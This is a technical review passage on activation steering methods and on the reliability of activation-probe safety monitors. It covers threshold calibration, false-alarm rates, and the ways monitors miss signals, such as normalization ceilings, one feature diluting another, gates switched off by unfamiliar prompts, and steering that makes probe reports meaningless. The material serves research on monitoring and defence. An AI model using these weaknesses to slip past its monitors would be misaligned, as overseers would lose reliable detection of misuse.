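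Aparin and Gaintseva then multiplied the length of the rotated activations by a factor β. At t = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behavior changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. This is evidence against the assumption, behind purely rotational methods, that activations should keep their original length. The best value of β at this target was also the largest they tried, so the ideal length may be greater.

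One suggested explanation is that length gives a token room to represent things, so a strong concept crowds out the context unless the activation grows. But every layer reads a normalized copy of the activation, in which the concept and the context have the same shares whatever the length. The update rule h_new = h + F(Norm(h)) offers another explanation. The next layer adds the same F whether or not the activation is lengthened, but after a rotation to t = 0.7 the original content is only 71% as long as usual, so F outweighs it more than it should. Scaling the activation by β = 1.2 brings the original content back to 86% of its usual length.

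Neither explanation fits another of their results. When they added one fixed vector to every token's activations and then scaled the activations back to their original lengths, the model behaved much as it did without the rescaling. This comparison also changes only length, so under either explanation the rescaling should have made a difference.

### Limiting the push by what is typical

A fixed steering strength α pushes every token equally, including tokens that already show the behavior. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates α for each token and layer, choosing the largest value that leaves the activation typical of prompts on which the model shows the target behavior without steering.

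To define "typical", the method records the last token's activation for many such prompts and keeps only the main directions in which the activations vary. It then measures a new activation's Mahalanobis distance from their average. This distance is in standard deviations, so a step of the same size counts for more in a direction where the activations vary little. The limit ε is the distance that 95% of the recorded activations stay within. Setting the distance of h + αv equal to ε gives a quadratic equation in α, and the method uses the larger solution.

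Suppose typical values in one dimension average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is two standard deviations above the average. The method pushes a token at 1 up by 9 and a token at 8 up by 2, so both end at 10, the far edge of the familiar range rather than its center.

The method can also leave the familiar range, because when no α brings the activation within the limit, it uses the α that comes closest. The directions it keeps explain only 40% of the variance, so it can't detect anything unusual in the other directions. Keeping more directions doesn't solve this, because distances become unreliable in high-dimensional spaces. Steering worked best when Vogels and colleagues kept 30–42% of the variance.

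The experiments covered six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and tested open-ended answers about three behaviors. A positive score is the share of unsuitable answers that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of suitable answers that it made unsuitable. The scores in the table are averages across models and behaviors.

| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.54 | 4.7 |
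| Plain steering, α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Plain steering, α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA, an earlier adaptive method | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In Gemma 2 2B, In-Distribution Steering had an average strength of 0.12 to 0.33 across layers and tokens, compared with 0.08 for plain steering at α = 1. Its higher score may therefore come partly from stronger steering. But a higher fixed strength wouldn't always have helped plain steering, whose average score was lower at α = 1.5 than at α = 1.

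For refusal, plain steering at α = 1 scored within 0.01 of In-Distribution Steering in three of the six models, and it produced text with lower perplexity in all three (6.9 against 7.9 in Gemma 2 2B, for example). The adaptive method's clearest benefit is therefore that one setting works across many models and behaviors, without a separate search for α.

Adapting the steering strength isn't enough to prevent collapse. MERA calculates its steering strength from a threshold that Vogels and colleagues calibrated on spam text messages. On harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity reached 27.5 with MERA, compared with 5.4 with In-Distribution Steering.

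### Switching steering off on unfamiliar prompts

A steering vector is built from one kind of example, but users also send other kinds of prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike those examples. Its method, COBRAS, rotates an activation in small steps toward nearby examples of the desired behavior and away from undesired ones, taking smaller steps if the activation already points the right way.

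The gate compares each new prompt with a set of reference prompts. If q is the share of reference prompts that lie closer to the examples than the new prompt does, the method multiplies its step size by

min(1, (1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where the researcher chooses p. With p = 0.7, steering keeps its full strength up to q = 0.7, falls to half at q = 0.85 and stops at q = 1.

Dalili and colleagues built the method using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. In Llama 3.1 8B with p = 0.7, the gate kept 85% of the steering strength on these questions, 50% on questions from Google searches, 31% on trivia, 7% on math word problems and none on MMLU.

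They also designed a simpler gate that measures only the distance to nearby undesired examples and works with any steering method. The next table shows its effect in the same model. The first score is the percentage of answers that are both true and informative, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | TruthfulQA, no gate | TruthfulQA, gate | Math, no gate | Math, gate | MMLU, no gate | MMLU, gate |
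|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | – | 48.7 | – | 61.6 | – |
| Plain addition | 61.0 | 58.6 | 15.8 | 48.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 61.7 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 63.6 | 1.3 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 61.6 |

SphericalSteer only rotates activations, so each one keeps its exact length, yet it destroyed the model's math ability. Preserving an activation's length is therefore not enough to keep it usable.

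The gate restores performance on math and general knowledge while lowering TruthfulQA scores by only 1.8 to 4.5 points across the methods tested. It leaves the model almost unsteered on math and general-knowledge prompts, so the model never has to do math well while being steered. This suits behaviors that matter only for a recognizable kind of prompt, but it is less suitable for a general property such as honesty. Its weakness as a safety measure is that anyone can turn off the steering by making a prompt look unfamiliar. The math and MMLU prompts also began with five worked examples, so the gate may have responded more to their format than to their subject.

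The trade-off remains on familiar prompts. Without the gate, COBRAS raised the share of truthful answers in Mistral 7B from 41.7% to 85.2% but lowered the share of informative answers from 94.8% to 80.3%.

The simple gate also needs careful calibration. It halves the steering at a chosen percentile of distances among the undesired examples. Moving this cutoff from the 98th percentile to the 99.5th raised COBRAS's TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut math accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. A typical math prompt lay at the 99.2nd percentile, so the higher cutoff allowed steering on most math prompts. The full gate, calibrated on prompts instead of answers, changed more gradually.

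COBRAS slows text generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and fewer steps reduces the slowdown to 7% but lowers the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

### Following a curved path

Rotation assumes that familiar activations lie on a sphere. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the shape from data using kernel principal component analysis, which describes each activation by combinations of its entries and their products. A surface that curves in the original space can be nearly flat in these coordinates, so a straight step in them becomes a curved path in the original space.

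If φ converts an activation to the new coordinates and φ⁻¹ approximately converts it back, the steered activation is

φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + (h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))).

The vector z points from the average of the undesired examples to the average of the desired ones in the new coordinates. The term in the last brackets adds back what the conversion lost.

Curvature matters when a push is large compared with the radius of the curve. A push of 5 units along the tangent from a point on a circle of radius 10 ends 1.2 units outside the circle. On a circle of radius 1, the same push ends 4.1 units outside. For small pushes, the straight and curved paths are almost the same.

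Raval and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data in 512 dimensions, with two classes of points on a sphere of radius 10/κ. Straight and curved steering performed similarly for κ below 2. For κ above about 8, straight steering moved points far off the sphere's surface, and the gap widened with steering strength. Curved steering came about as close to the target class as straight steering, or closer, in 72.9% of conditions.

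Results in language models were mixed. The first four rows give the largest increase in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behavior, in percentage points. The remaining rows give the change in a judge model's score out of 100 for open-ended answers.

| Behavior | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
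| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method won in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones. These figures measure effect alone, so they don't show whether a curved path produces better text than a straight one with the same effect.

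The evidence that curvature causes the advantage in real models is also incomplete. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress activations, then divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They take ratios other than 1 as a sign of curvature. But the first distance is measured in the original space and the second in the compressed space, so a flat surface can also give a ratio of 2 if decompression doubles all distances. Variation in the ratio across a surface would be better evidence of curvature than the size of the ratio.

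To decide when to use the curved method, the paper proposes checking whether it moves an activation farther when the paired example of the opposite behavior is farther away. The correlation between these two distances was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, and −0.42 for accepting correction, where the curved method lost the comparison in Llama. In Phi, however, the curved method's largest gain was on accepting correction, so the check may not carry over between models.

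The method needs more data and computation than plain steering. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset, and the two conversions may slow the generation of each token.

### Moving a feature only as far as a target

Targeted steering checks each token's value on the steered feature and changes it only if it is too low. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared two such methods with plain, uniform steering. They train a probe to separate honest from dishonest answers, or compassionate from dismissive ones. The probe supplies a direction d of length 1 and a boundary value m. If a token's feature activation is a = h · d and a is below m, the methods replace h as follows:

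- **Steer to target:** h + (s − a)d, which sets the feature to a fixed value s near the average of the good examples.
- **Steer to mirror image:** h + 2α(m − a)d, which for α = 1 moves the token as far above the boundary as it was below.

Tokens at or above the boundary stay the same. Suppose bad examples average 1 and good ones average 7, with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 4. Uniform steering with α = 1 adds 6, the full difference between the two averages, to every token.

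| Feature activation before steering | Uniform | To target 7 | To mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 9.9 | 7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

Uniform steering pushes tokens that needed no correction to values the feature never normally takes. The two targeted methods, steering to a target and mirroring, keep the feature within its usual range, although its combination with other features can still be unusual. Steering to a target gives all the corrected tokens the same feature value, as clamping does. Mirroring keeps the differences between their values but reverses their order.

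The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with system prompts (instructions given before a conversation) telling it to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that scored highest on honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90% of the normal model's coherence. At these settings, honesty scores were about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence of about 87 to 89. Compassion scores were about 71 to 78, with coherence of about 87 to 95.

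This comparison is fairer than most because it applied one coherence rule to all methods, although the effects weren't exactly equal. The methods differed mainly in abilities the rule didn't cover. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three general benchmarks, including MMLU, while the mirror method preserved them best. In long conversations, uniform steering caused the most repetition and the mirror method the least. During ten-turn conversations about distressing experiences, coherence declined under uniform steering but not under the targeted methods.

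Steering to a target reduced Llama's general abilities when the goal was honesty. The method kept correcting tokens that needed no correction, because ordinary text unrelated to honesty fell near or below the boundary. This can happen because a boundary between two kinds of example doesn't show where neutral text lies.

Of the two targeted methods, the mirror method preserved more ability but changed behavior less. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, the target method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. Herbster and colleagues also had models play Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors deceive the other players. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method.

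### Activation capping

Activation capping is a similar method for keeping a chatbot in its usual role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) defines a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters it can play. Despite its name, capping sets a minimum on this direction. If d is the direction with length 1 and τ is the minimum, then

h becomes h + max(0, τ − h · d)d.

The minimum is the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 samples in which the models answered questions as themselves or as other characters. It is also close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so some of those answers must fall below it and be changed by capping. Capping had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once, and in Qwen3-32B the best range was layers 46 to 53.

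A minimum taken from one kind of text can be wrong for another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages. If a language's normal answers lie below the English minimum, capping pushes them upward. The familiar range therefore has to come from data that match how the model is used.

### Do these methods escape the trade-off?

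Within a single layer and token, no steering method can increase a feature's share of the normalized activation without shrinking the share left for everything else. The squares of the two shares must sum to 1, so giving the feature a share of 0.7 leaves 0.71 for the rest. A method can still do better by choosing a cleaner direction (for example, by removing its sharp parts), steering fewer tokens and prompts, or stopping sooner. Targeted steering and gates improve results mostly by not steering where it isn't needed.

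A fair test would tune every method to the same effect and then compare text quality, or plot effect against quality over a range of strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva came closest, plotting effect against perplexity for five methods. No method was best throughout. Rotation to a fixed target had the strongest effects at moderate targets, while the matching addition gave much better text at high targets. Herbster and colleagues held all methods to the same minimum coherence. The other comparisons mostly used one or two strengths of plain steering, or didn't report text quality. They show that the new methods are better than plain steering at particular settings, but not that plain steering can't match them at any setting.

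### A procedure for choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule from their theory. The first step is to find the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates and to rule out everything above it. The second is to look within the remaining range for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping quality within a set budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy. Combined with the experimental results, the rule suggests this procedure:

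1. Measure the typical activation length at the chosen layer, leaving out the first token, and convert strengths to relative strength r. A sweep from 0.05 to 1 is a reasonable start, since at r = 1 a perpendicular vector already has as large a share as all the original content.
2. At each strength, compare the model's next-token predictions across unrelated prompts. If a few tokens take most of the probability, or the predictions become nearly the same for every prompt, the strength is too high. Generate full answers as well, because text can start repeating long before the predictions stop depending on the prompt.
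3. Set the quality budget before looking at the effect. Include factual accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks if they matter for the application, since a coherence score like the one Herbster and colleagues used detects neither.
4. Choose the strength with the greatest effect within the budget, scoring effect and quality on the same answers. Test the whole range, because the effect can peak and then fall.
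5. Check the chosen strength on new prompts, in long conversations, and on prompts that need no steering.
6. If no strength passes, or the best one varies widely between prompts, try a targeted method or a different layer or vector before raising the budget.

The ratings Braun and colleagues collected for simplified summaries illustrate the rule. The first step rules out strengths of 2 and above, where fluency had fallen by more than half. If the budget allows a loss of up to 0.05 each in fluency and faithfulness to the source, strengths of 0.5 and 1 stay within that budget, but 1.5 doesn't. The judge rated the text slightly simpler at 0.5 than at 1, so the rule selects 0.5.

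## Can a monitor be trusted when a feature exceeds its calibrated values?

A monitor reads the same feature activations that steering changes, and it raises an alarm when one of them passes a threshold. Researchers can count the monitor's mistakes for values that occur in the data used to set the threshold. They have no such data for higher values, so trusting an alarm there requires assuming that a larger activation means more of the same thing. The formulas for probes and normalization show several ways this assumption can fail. Tests of monitors mostly measure a more ordinary problem, which is that a threshold can produce far more or far fewer alarms than intended on new data.

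### How researchers set a threshold

To calibrate a monitor, researchers record its scores on labeled examples and decide how many false alarms they can accept. If they have 1,000 harmless conversations and accept alarms on 1% of them, they set the threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. They then measure what fraction of the harmful examples score above that threshold.

Developers balance false alarms and missed attacks differently. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, mostly chose thresholds at which a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and chose the threshold that minimized a weighted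 average of errors. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

A low false-alarm rate takes many examples to establish. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, requires 95% confidence that the true rate is at most α (here a rate, not a steering strength). Even a threshold at the highest harmless score then needs

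m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

independent harmless examples. The formula limits the chance that the sample contains none of the highest-scoring share α of harmless cases, which is (1 − α)^m. A rate of 10% needs 29 examples and a rate of 5% needs 59. By the same formula, 0.1% needs 2,995.

The calibration examples must also match the unit that the false-alarm limit applies to, such as a single check or a whole session. Gao calculates that if a monitor checks a task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 40% chance of raising at least one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates on whole sessions, so that at most 5% of harmless sessions contain any alarm.

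A monitor can rank examples well and still miss harmful ones at the threshold used to flag them. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Gao tested monitors that predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will follow instructions planted in a tool output it has just read. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. A few high-scoring harmless examples can push a threshold above nearly all harmful ones without lowering AUROC much.

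Calibrating a monitor's threshold doesn't establish what scores far above the calibration data mean. Suppose harmless examples score up to 6, harmful ones score between 4 and 12, and the threshold is 6. A new score of 40 triggers an alarm, but no calibration example scored above 12, so the data can't show whether the new score indicates severe harm or something unrelated that lies partly along the direction the monitor measures.

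### The score keeps rising after the behavior levels off

Three faults follow from the arithmetic of linear probes and normalization, but no one seems to have measured how often they occur in deployed monitors.

First, a linear probe can give a misleading measure of severity, because its score changes by the same amount with each unit of steering while behavior can level off or reverse. The next table compares the simplicity ratings that Braun and colleagues measured for steered summaries with the scores of a hypothetical probe, which rise by 2 per unit of steering.

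| Steering strength | Probe score (derived) | Rated simplicity (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.53 |

The least simple text gets the highest probe score, so an operator who reviewed alarms from highest score to lowest would see broken output first and the clearest examples last.

Converting a monitor's scores to probabilities doesn't make them trustworthy beyond the calibrated range. Log-odds of 10 and 20 correspond to probabilities of 99.995% and 99.9999998%. The extra certainty comes only from distance along the direction, as it does in ReLU classifiers far from their training data.

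A better conversion fits the scores to measured outcomes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues found that their probes' predictions of a model's story ratings were systematically off. They largely corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall. Such a curve can capture behavior that levels off within the calibration data but not behavior that reverses, and there is no data to fit it to above the highest calibration score.

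### A normalized score has a ceiling

Some probes read activations after normalization. RMSNorm without learned scaling factors or a bias gives every activation a length of √d, where d is the number of entries. A linear probe with weights w and no bias of its own then satisfies

w · x ≤ ‖w‖ √d,

with equality only if the activation points exactly along w. For d = 4,096 and weights of length 0.1, the ceiling is 6.4. If the score is a log-odds, the highest possible probability is 99.83%, so an alarm set at 99.9% never occurs. Learned scaling factors and biases move the ceiling but don't remove it.

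Thresholds just below the ceiling are also impractical. If the activation starts perpendicular to w, pushing it along w at relative strength r gives a score of 6.4 × r/√(1 + r²), which is 4.5 at r = 1 and 5.7 at r = 2. The score doesn't reach 6 until r = 2.7, several times the strength that turned a small Llama model's answers into gibberish.

A threshold taken from normalized calibration scores can't exceed the ceiling, but one copied from a probe on raw activations or raised as a safety margin can. The monitor then never raises an alarm, so it has no false alarms, which can look like success. In a related case, Gao's test with browser agents had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate. The procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity and reported that the monitor had abstained, instead of reporting a false-alarm rate of zero.

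### A large feature can hide another one

Normalization also makes a score depend on everything else in the activation. Suppose a monitored feature scores 5 and the threshold is 3. A second feature, perpendicular to everything else, then grows to a relative strength of r = 3. By the dilution formula for normalized activations, the monitored score falls to 1/√10, or 32%, of its previous value. The new score of 1.6 triggers no alarm, although the feature's raw value hasn't changed. Even r = 1.33 is enough to bring the score down to the threshold.

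Whether the lower score is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. Later layers also read a normalized copy of the activation, so the monitored feature may have less influence on the output, and the lower score could be right for a monitor meant to predict behavior. But a monitor meant to detect what a user asked for misses the request, which is still there.

Probes on raw activations, by contrast, can raise false alarms when an unrelated feature is unusually large. Suppose a typical activation has length 100, the probe's direction has length 1 and the threshold is 10. An unrelated feature of length 300 with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to the probe's direction adds 15 to the score, which causes a false alarm. Scaling the activation back to length 100 would reduce that contribution to 4.7. Normalization therefore prevents some false alarms but causes some missed detections.

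### What feature activations mean at different levels

An SAE feature can serve as a monitor without labeled training examples, but its description has to fit the activations that trigger the alarm. Templeton and colleagues tested this fit for four Claude 3 Sonnet features, including those for the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations all fit the feature's description well, and weaker activations fit it less well.

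The bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations included text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The transit feature even activated weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength of a feature might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. Weak activations could also come from interference between overlapping directions, errors by the SAE, or a slightly wrong description of the feature. These explanations have different consequences for a monitor. For example, if strength represents confidence, a higher score means the concept is more likely to be present, but not that the case is more serious.

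Critics in a forum discussion of these results said that the features are named after their strongest activations. By the researchers' own ratings, a typical activation of the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. One reply was that counting every activation equally overstates the weak ones, because removing them affects the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Suppose that out of 100 activations, 60 have a value of 1 and are irrelevant, 30 have a value of 3 and are loosely related, and 10 have a value of 8 and are exact matches. The exact matches make up 10% of the count but 35% of the total activation.

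According to the same reply, weak activations still matter because later computations may use them in combination with other features. A feature's name can therefore be accurate at high values without explaining what the feature does at low values.

The criticism applies mainly to monitors with low thresholds. In the example, all alarms are correct at a threshold of 5, but 60% are irrelevant at a threshold of 0.5. Neither side's evidence covers values above the observed maximum. The clamping experiments do reach such values, but they show what the model does when someone forces a feature that high. Using a monitor at those values requires knowing what kind of text would bring the feature there without intervention.

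A feature must also respond whenever its concept is present, which is harder to test. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. For broader concepts, one feature is probably not enough. The code error feature responded to a misspelled variable in three programming languages and to division by zero, but the researchers suspect that many other features represent other kinds of errors, so low activation of this one feature is weak evidence that code is correct.

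### Monitoring a model while steering it

If an operator steers a model along the direction that a monitor reads, the monitor partly measures the operator's intervention. Suppose the monitor scores each token by projecting its activation onto a unit vector d. Harmless tokens score about 1, harmful ones score about 10, and the alarm threshold is 8. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes every score at that layer by α(v · d). If this change is +10, harmless tokens score about 11 and every token triggers an alarm. If it is −6, harmful tokens score about 4 and no token does.

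At the edited layer, subtracting α(v · d) from a raw score recovers its value from just before the edit. At later layers, the score also includes the model's response to steering, so this subtraction no longer works. Clamping is worse because it gives every token the same value, so the original values can't be recovered.

The two uses of a direction can easily coincide. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the steering directions also serve as monitors. The method projects the last token's activation onto them and predicts whether a concept is present. *RAPTOR* (2026) links steering and monitoring even more closely by choosing the steering strength that makes a probe report a probability of 0.9999. That probability is a log-odds of 9.21, so the required strength is

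α = (9.21 − s) / (w · v),

where s is the probe's score before steering. If s is −2 and w · v is 0.5, α must be 22.4. The probe's report is then true by construction and provides no evidence about the model's behavior.

In experiments, a probe's reading can change without a matching change in the model's behavior. When Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward happiness with a probe's weights at one layer, the change faded before it could affect the story ratings, but a monitor's reading at that layer would have indicated a happier story. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compared models of several sizes at several stages of training. In some of them, pushing along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested.

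*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct more often, including using a probe's weights as the direction. In these small tests, every method changed the output, but none consistently improved it on new questions.

One reason for the gap is that the best direction for reading a concept often differs from the direction along which the concept varies. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, an ideal linear probe for two classes with bell-shaped variation has weights

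w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ describes the variation within each class. The probe gives less weight to directions with a lot of unrelated variation.

In one example, an activation has two entries, whose class averages differ by 1 and 5 and whose variances within each class are 1 and 100. The difference between averages, Δμ, is (1, 5), but the probe's weights are (1, 0.05), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.24. Adding Δμ to the activation raises the probe's score by 1.25. Adding an equally long vector along the probe's weights raises the score by 5.1, about four times as much, but moves the activation only a quarter as far along Δμ. In this example, a monitor overstates the effect of steering most when the steering vector is the probe's own weights.

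A separate detector could check for steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) derives how detectable an added vector is to the best linear detector, assuming bell-shaped variation between prompts:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The ratio of a steering push's length to the standard deviation of normal activations in its direction grows in proportion to α. It is largest where activations vary little, so a push of length 6 gives a ratio of 3 where the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.5 where it is 12. An operator who knows the steering vector can account for it, so a detector based on this ratio is more useful to someone who doesn't know whether a model is being steered.

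### Do thresholds hold on new data?

Measured false-alarm rates can be much higher or lower than intended. The next table shows results for two sets of monitors with fixed thresholds. Alfano and colleagues built one set to detect the misuse of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, for cyberattacks. These monitors normalize activations before reading them and keep a memory of earlier tokens.

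| Source | New data | Intended false alarms | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | Agent sessions from the same sources as the calibration data | 5% | 5.44% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Ordinary coding sessions | 5% | 0.56% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Short harmless security requests | 5% | 5.73% |
| Gao | Inputs that may involve high stakes | 10% | 1.99% |
| Gao | Requests the model may refuse | 10% | 8.72% |
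| Gao | Agents that encounter planted instructions | 10% | 18.67% |

Gao calculates that a result as high as the last one would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the test data must have differed from the calibration data. A steady false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee steady detection. The monitor for Beam detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agent sessions but only 78.7% of short harmful requests.

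Prompt length alone can move a probe's scores out of their calibrated range. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with an attack somewhere inside a large body of code.

| How the probe combines token scores | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
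| Average of a linear score | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average of a linear score | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Sum of the highest scores on 20 separate measures | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

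Averaging scores across a prompt misses attacks because the harmless tokens dilute the high scores. If 50 tokens score 10 and the rest of a 900,000-token prompt scores −1, the average is still −0.999. Using the maximum score causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain more extreme values. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A prompt of 1,000 harmless tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 has a 59% chance. A score that is rare in short prompts can therefore be normal in long ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

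Anthropic set the thresholds of two text-classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On real traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, a shift in the harmless direction. A later system, which uses a probe to screen all traffic, refused 0.05%. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe raised more alarms than the text classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

### Should extreme scores decide alone?

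Both companies' systems combine a probe that takes little compute with a language model that reads the text, but they treat extreme scores differently. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send only the prompts with scores in between to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though with wide error bars. This suggests that a probe's extreme scores are its most reliable ones within the tested data, but it doesn't show that reliability keeps improving for scores outside the tested range.

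Anthropic's system sends every exchange with a high probe score, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's. An extreme probe score can still outweigh the classifier's score. If the probe gives 40 and the classifier gives −10, the final score is 17.5, which strongly indicates harm.

Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores so that one token with a spuriously high score can't cause an alarm. They average over 16 tokens in training and use a moving average in deployment. This works for moderate spikes but can fail for very large ones. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0 and 15 of 16 tokens score −4. If the remaining token scores 20, the average is −2.5 and there is no alarm. If it scores 100, the average is 2.5 and that one token causes an alarm.

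Capping each score at the highest value in the calibration data would limit both problems. With a cap of 6, the combined score in the first example falls from 17.5 to −1.2, and the average in the second falls from 2.5 to −3.4. The arithmetic supports this remedy, but it still needs testing. Capping also hides that a score was unusual, so the monitor should separately record which scores it capped.

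### Checking whether an activation is familiar

A range check measures how far an activation is from the calibration data, separately from the property being monitored. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance from an input's activation to the average for safe inputs and to the average for unsafe ones. If both distances exceed a limit, it flags the input as unfamiliar. An input can therefore be closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one, yet too far from both for the monitor's verdict to be trusted.

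Such a check doesn't need examples of failure. The monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) learns what is normal and sets its threshold using only an agent's successful runs. It scores a new run by its largest distance from normal at any step, so longer runs probably need a higher threshold, as longer prompts do.

Distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether it is harmful. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes this point about detecting false statements and describes a refinement, relative Mahalanobis distance, which takes an input's distance from the task's examples and subtracts its distance from a broad collection of text. If these distances are 90 and 85 for one input, and 90 and 60 for another, the relative distances are 5 and 30. The first input is rare in general, whereas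 the second is unusual mainly for this task.

A check on the whole activation can miss a single extreme feature. If activations with 4,096 entries followed a bell curve in every direction, their Mahalanobis distance would be about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Raising one feature to five standard deviations above its average increases the distance only to √(64² + 5²) = 64.2, which is well within normal variation. At 40 standard deviations, the distance is about 75 and easy to detect. A monitor should therefore check the range of the monitored feature as well as the distance of the whole activation, which can also detect other very large features and some unusual combinations.

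### Where to read and what to report

Direct evidence supports having a monitor read more than one layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of harmful exchanges, and that probes on fewer layers did worse. If an operator also steers the model, the monitor should read at least one layer well after the layer where the steering is applied. The fading effect in Llama supports this, although it was observed in only one model and for a few concepts.

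No test seems to have compared raw and normalized readings for extreme features. The derived faults suggest recording both, because the two readings err in opposite directions. A high raw reading with a low normalized reading suggests that another feature is diluting the monitored one.

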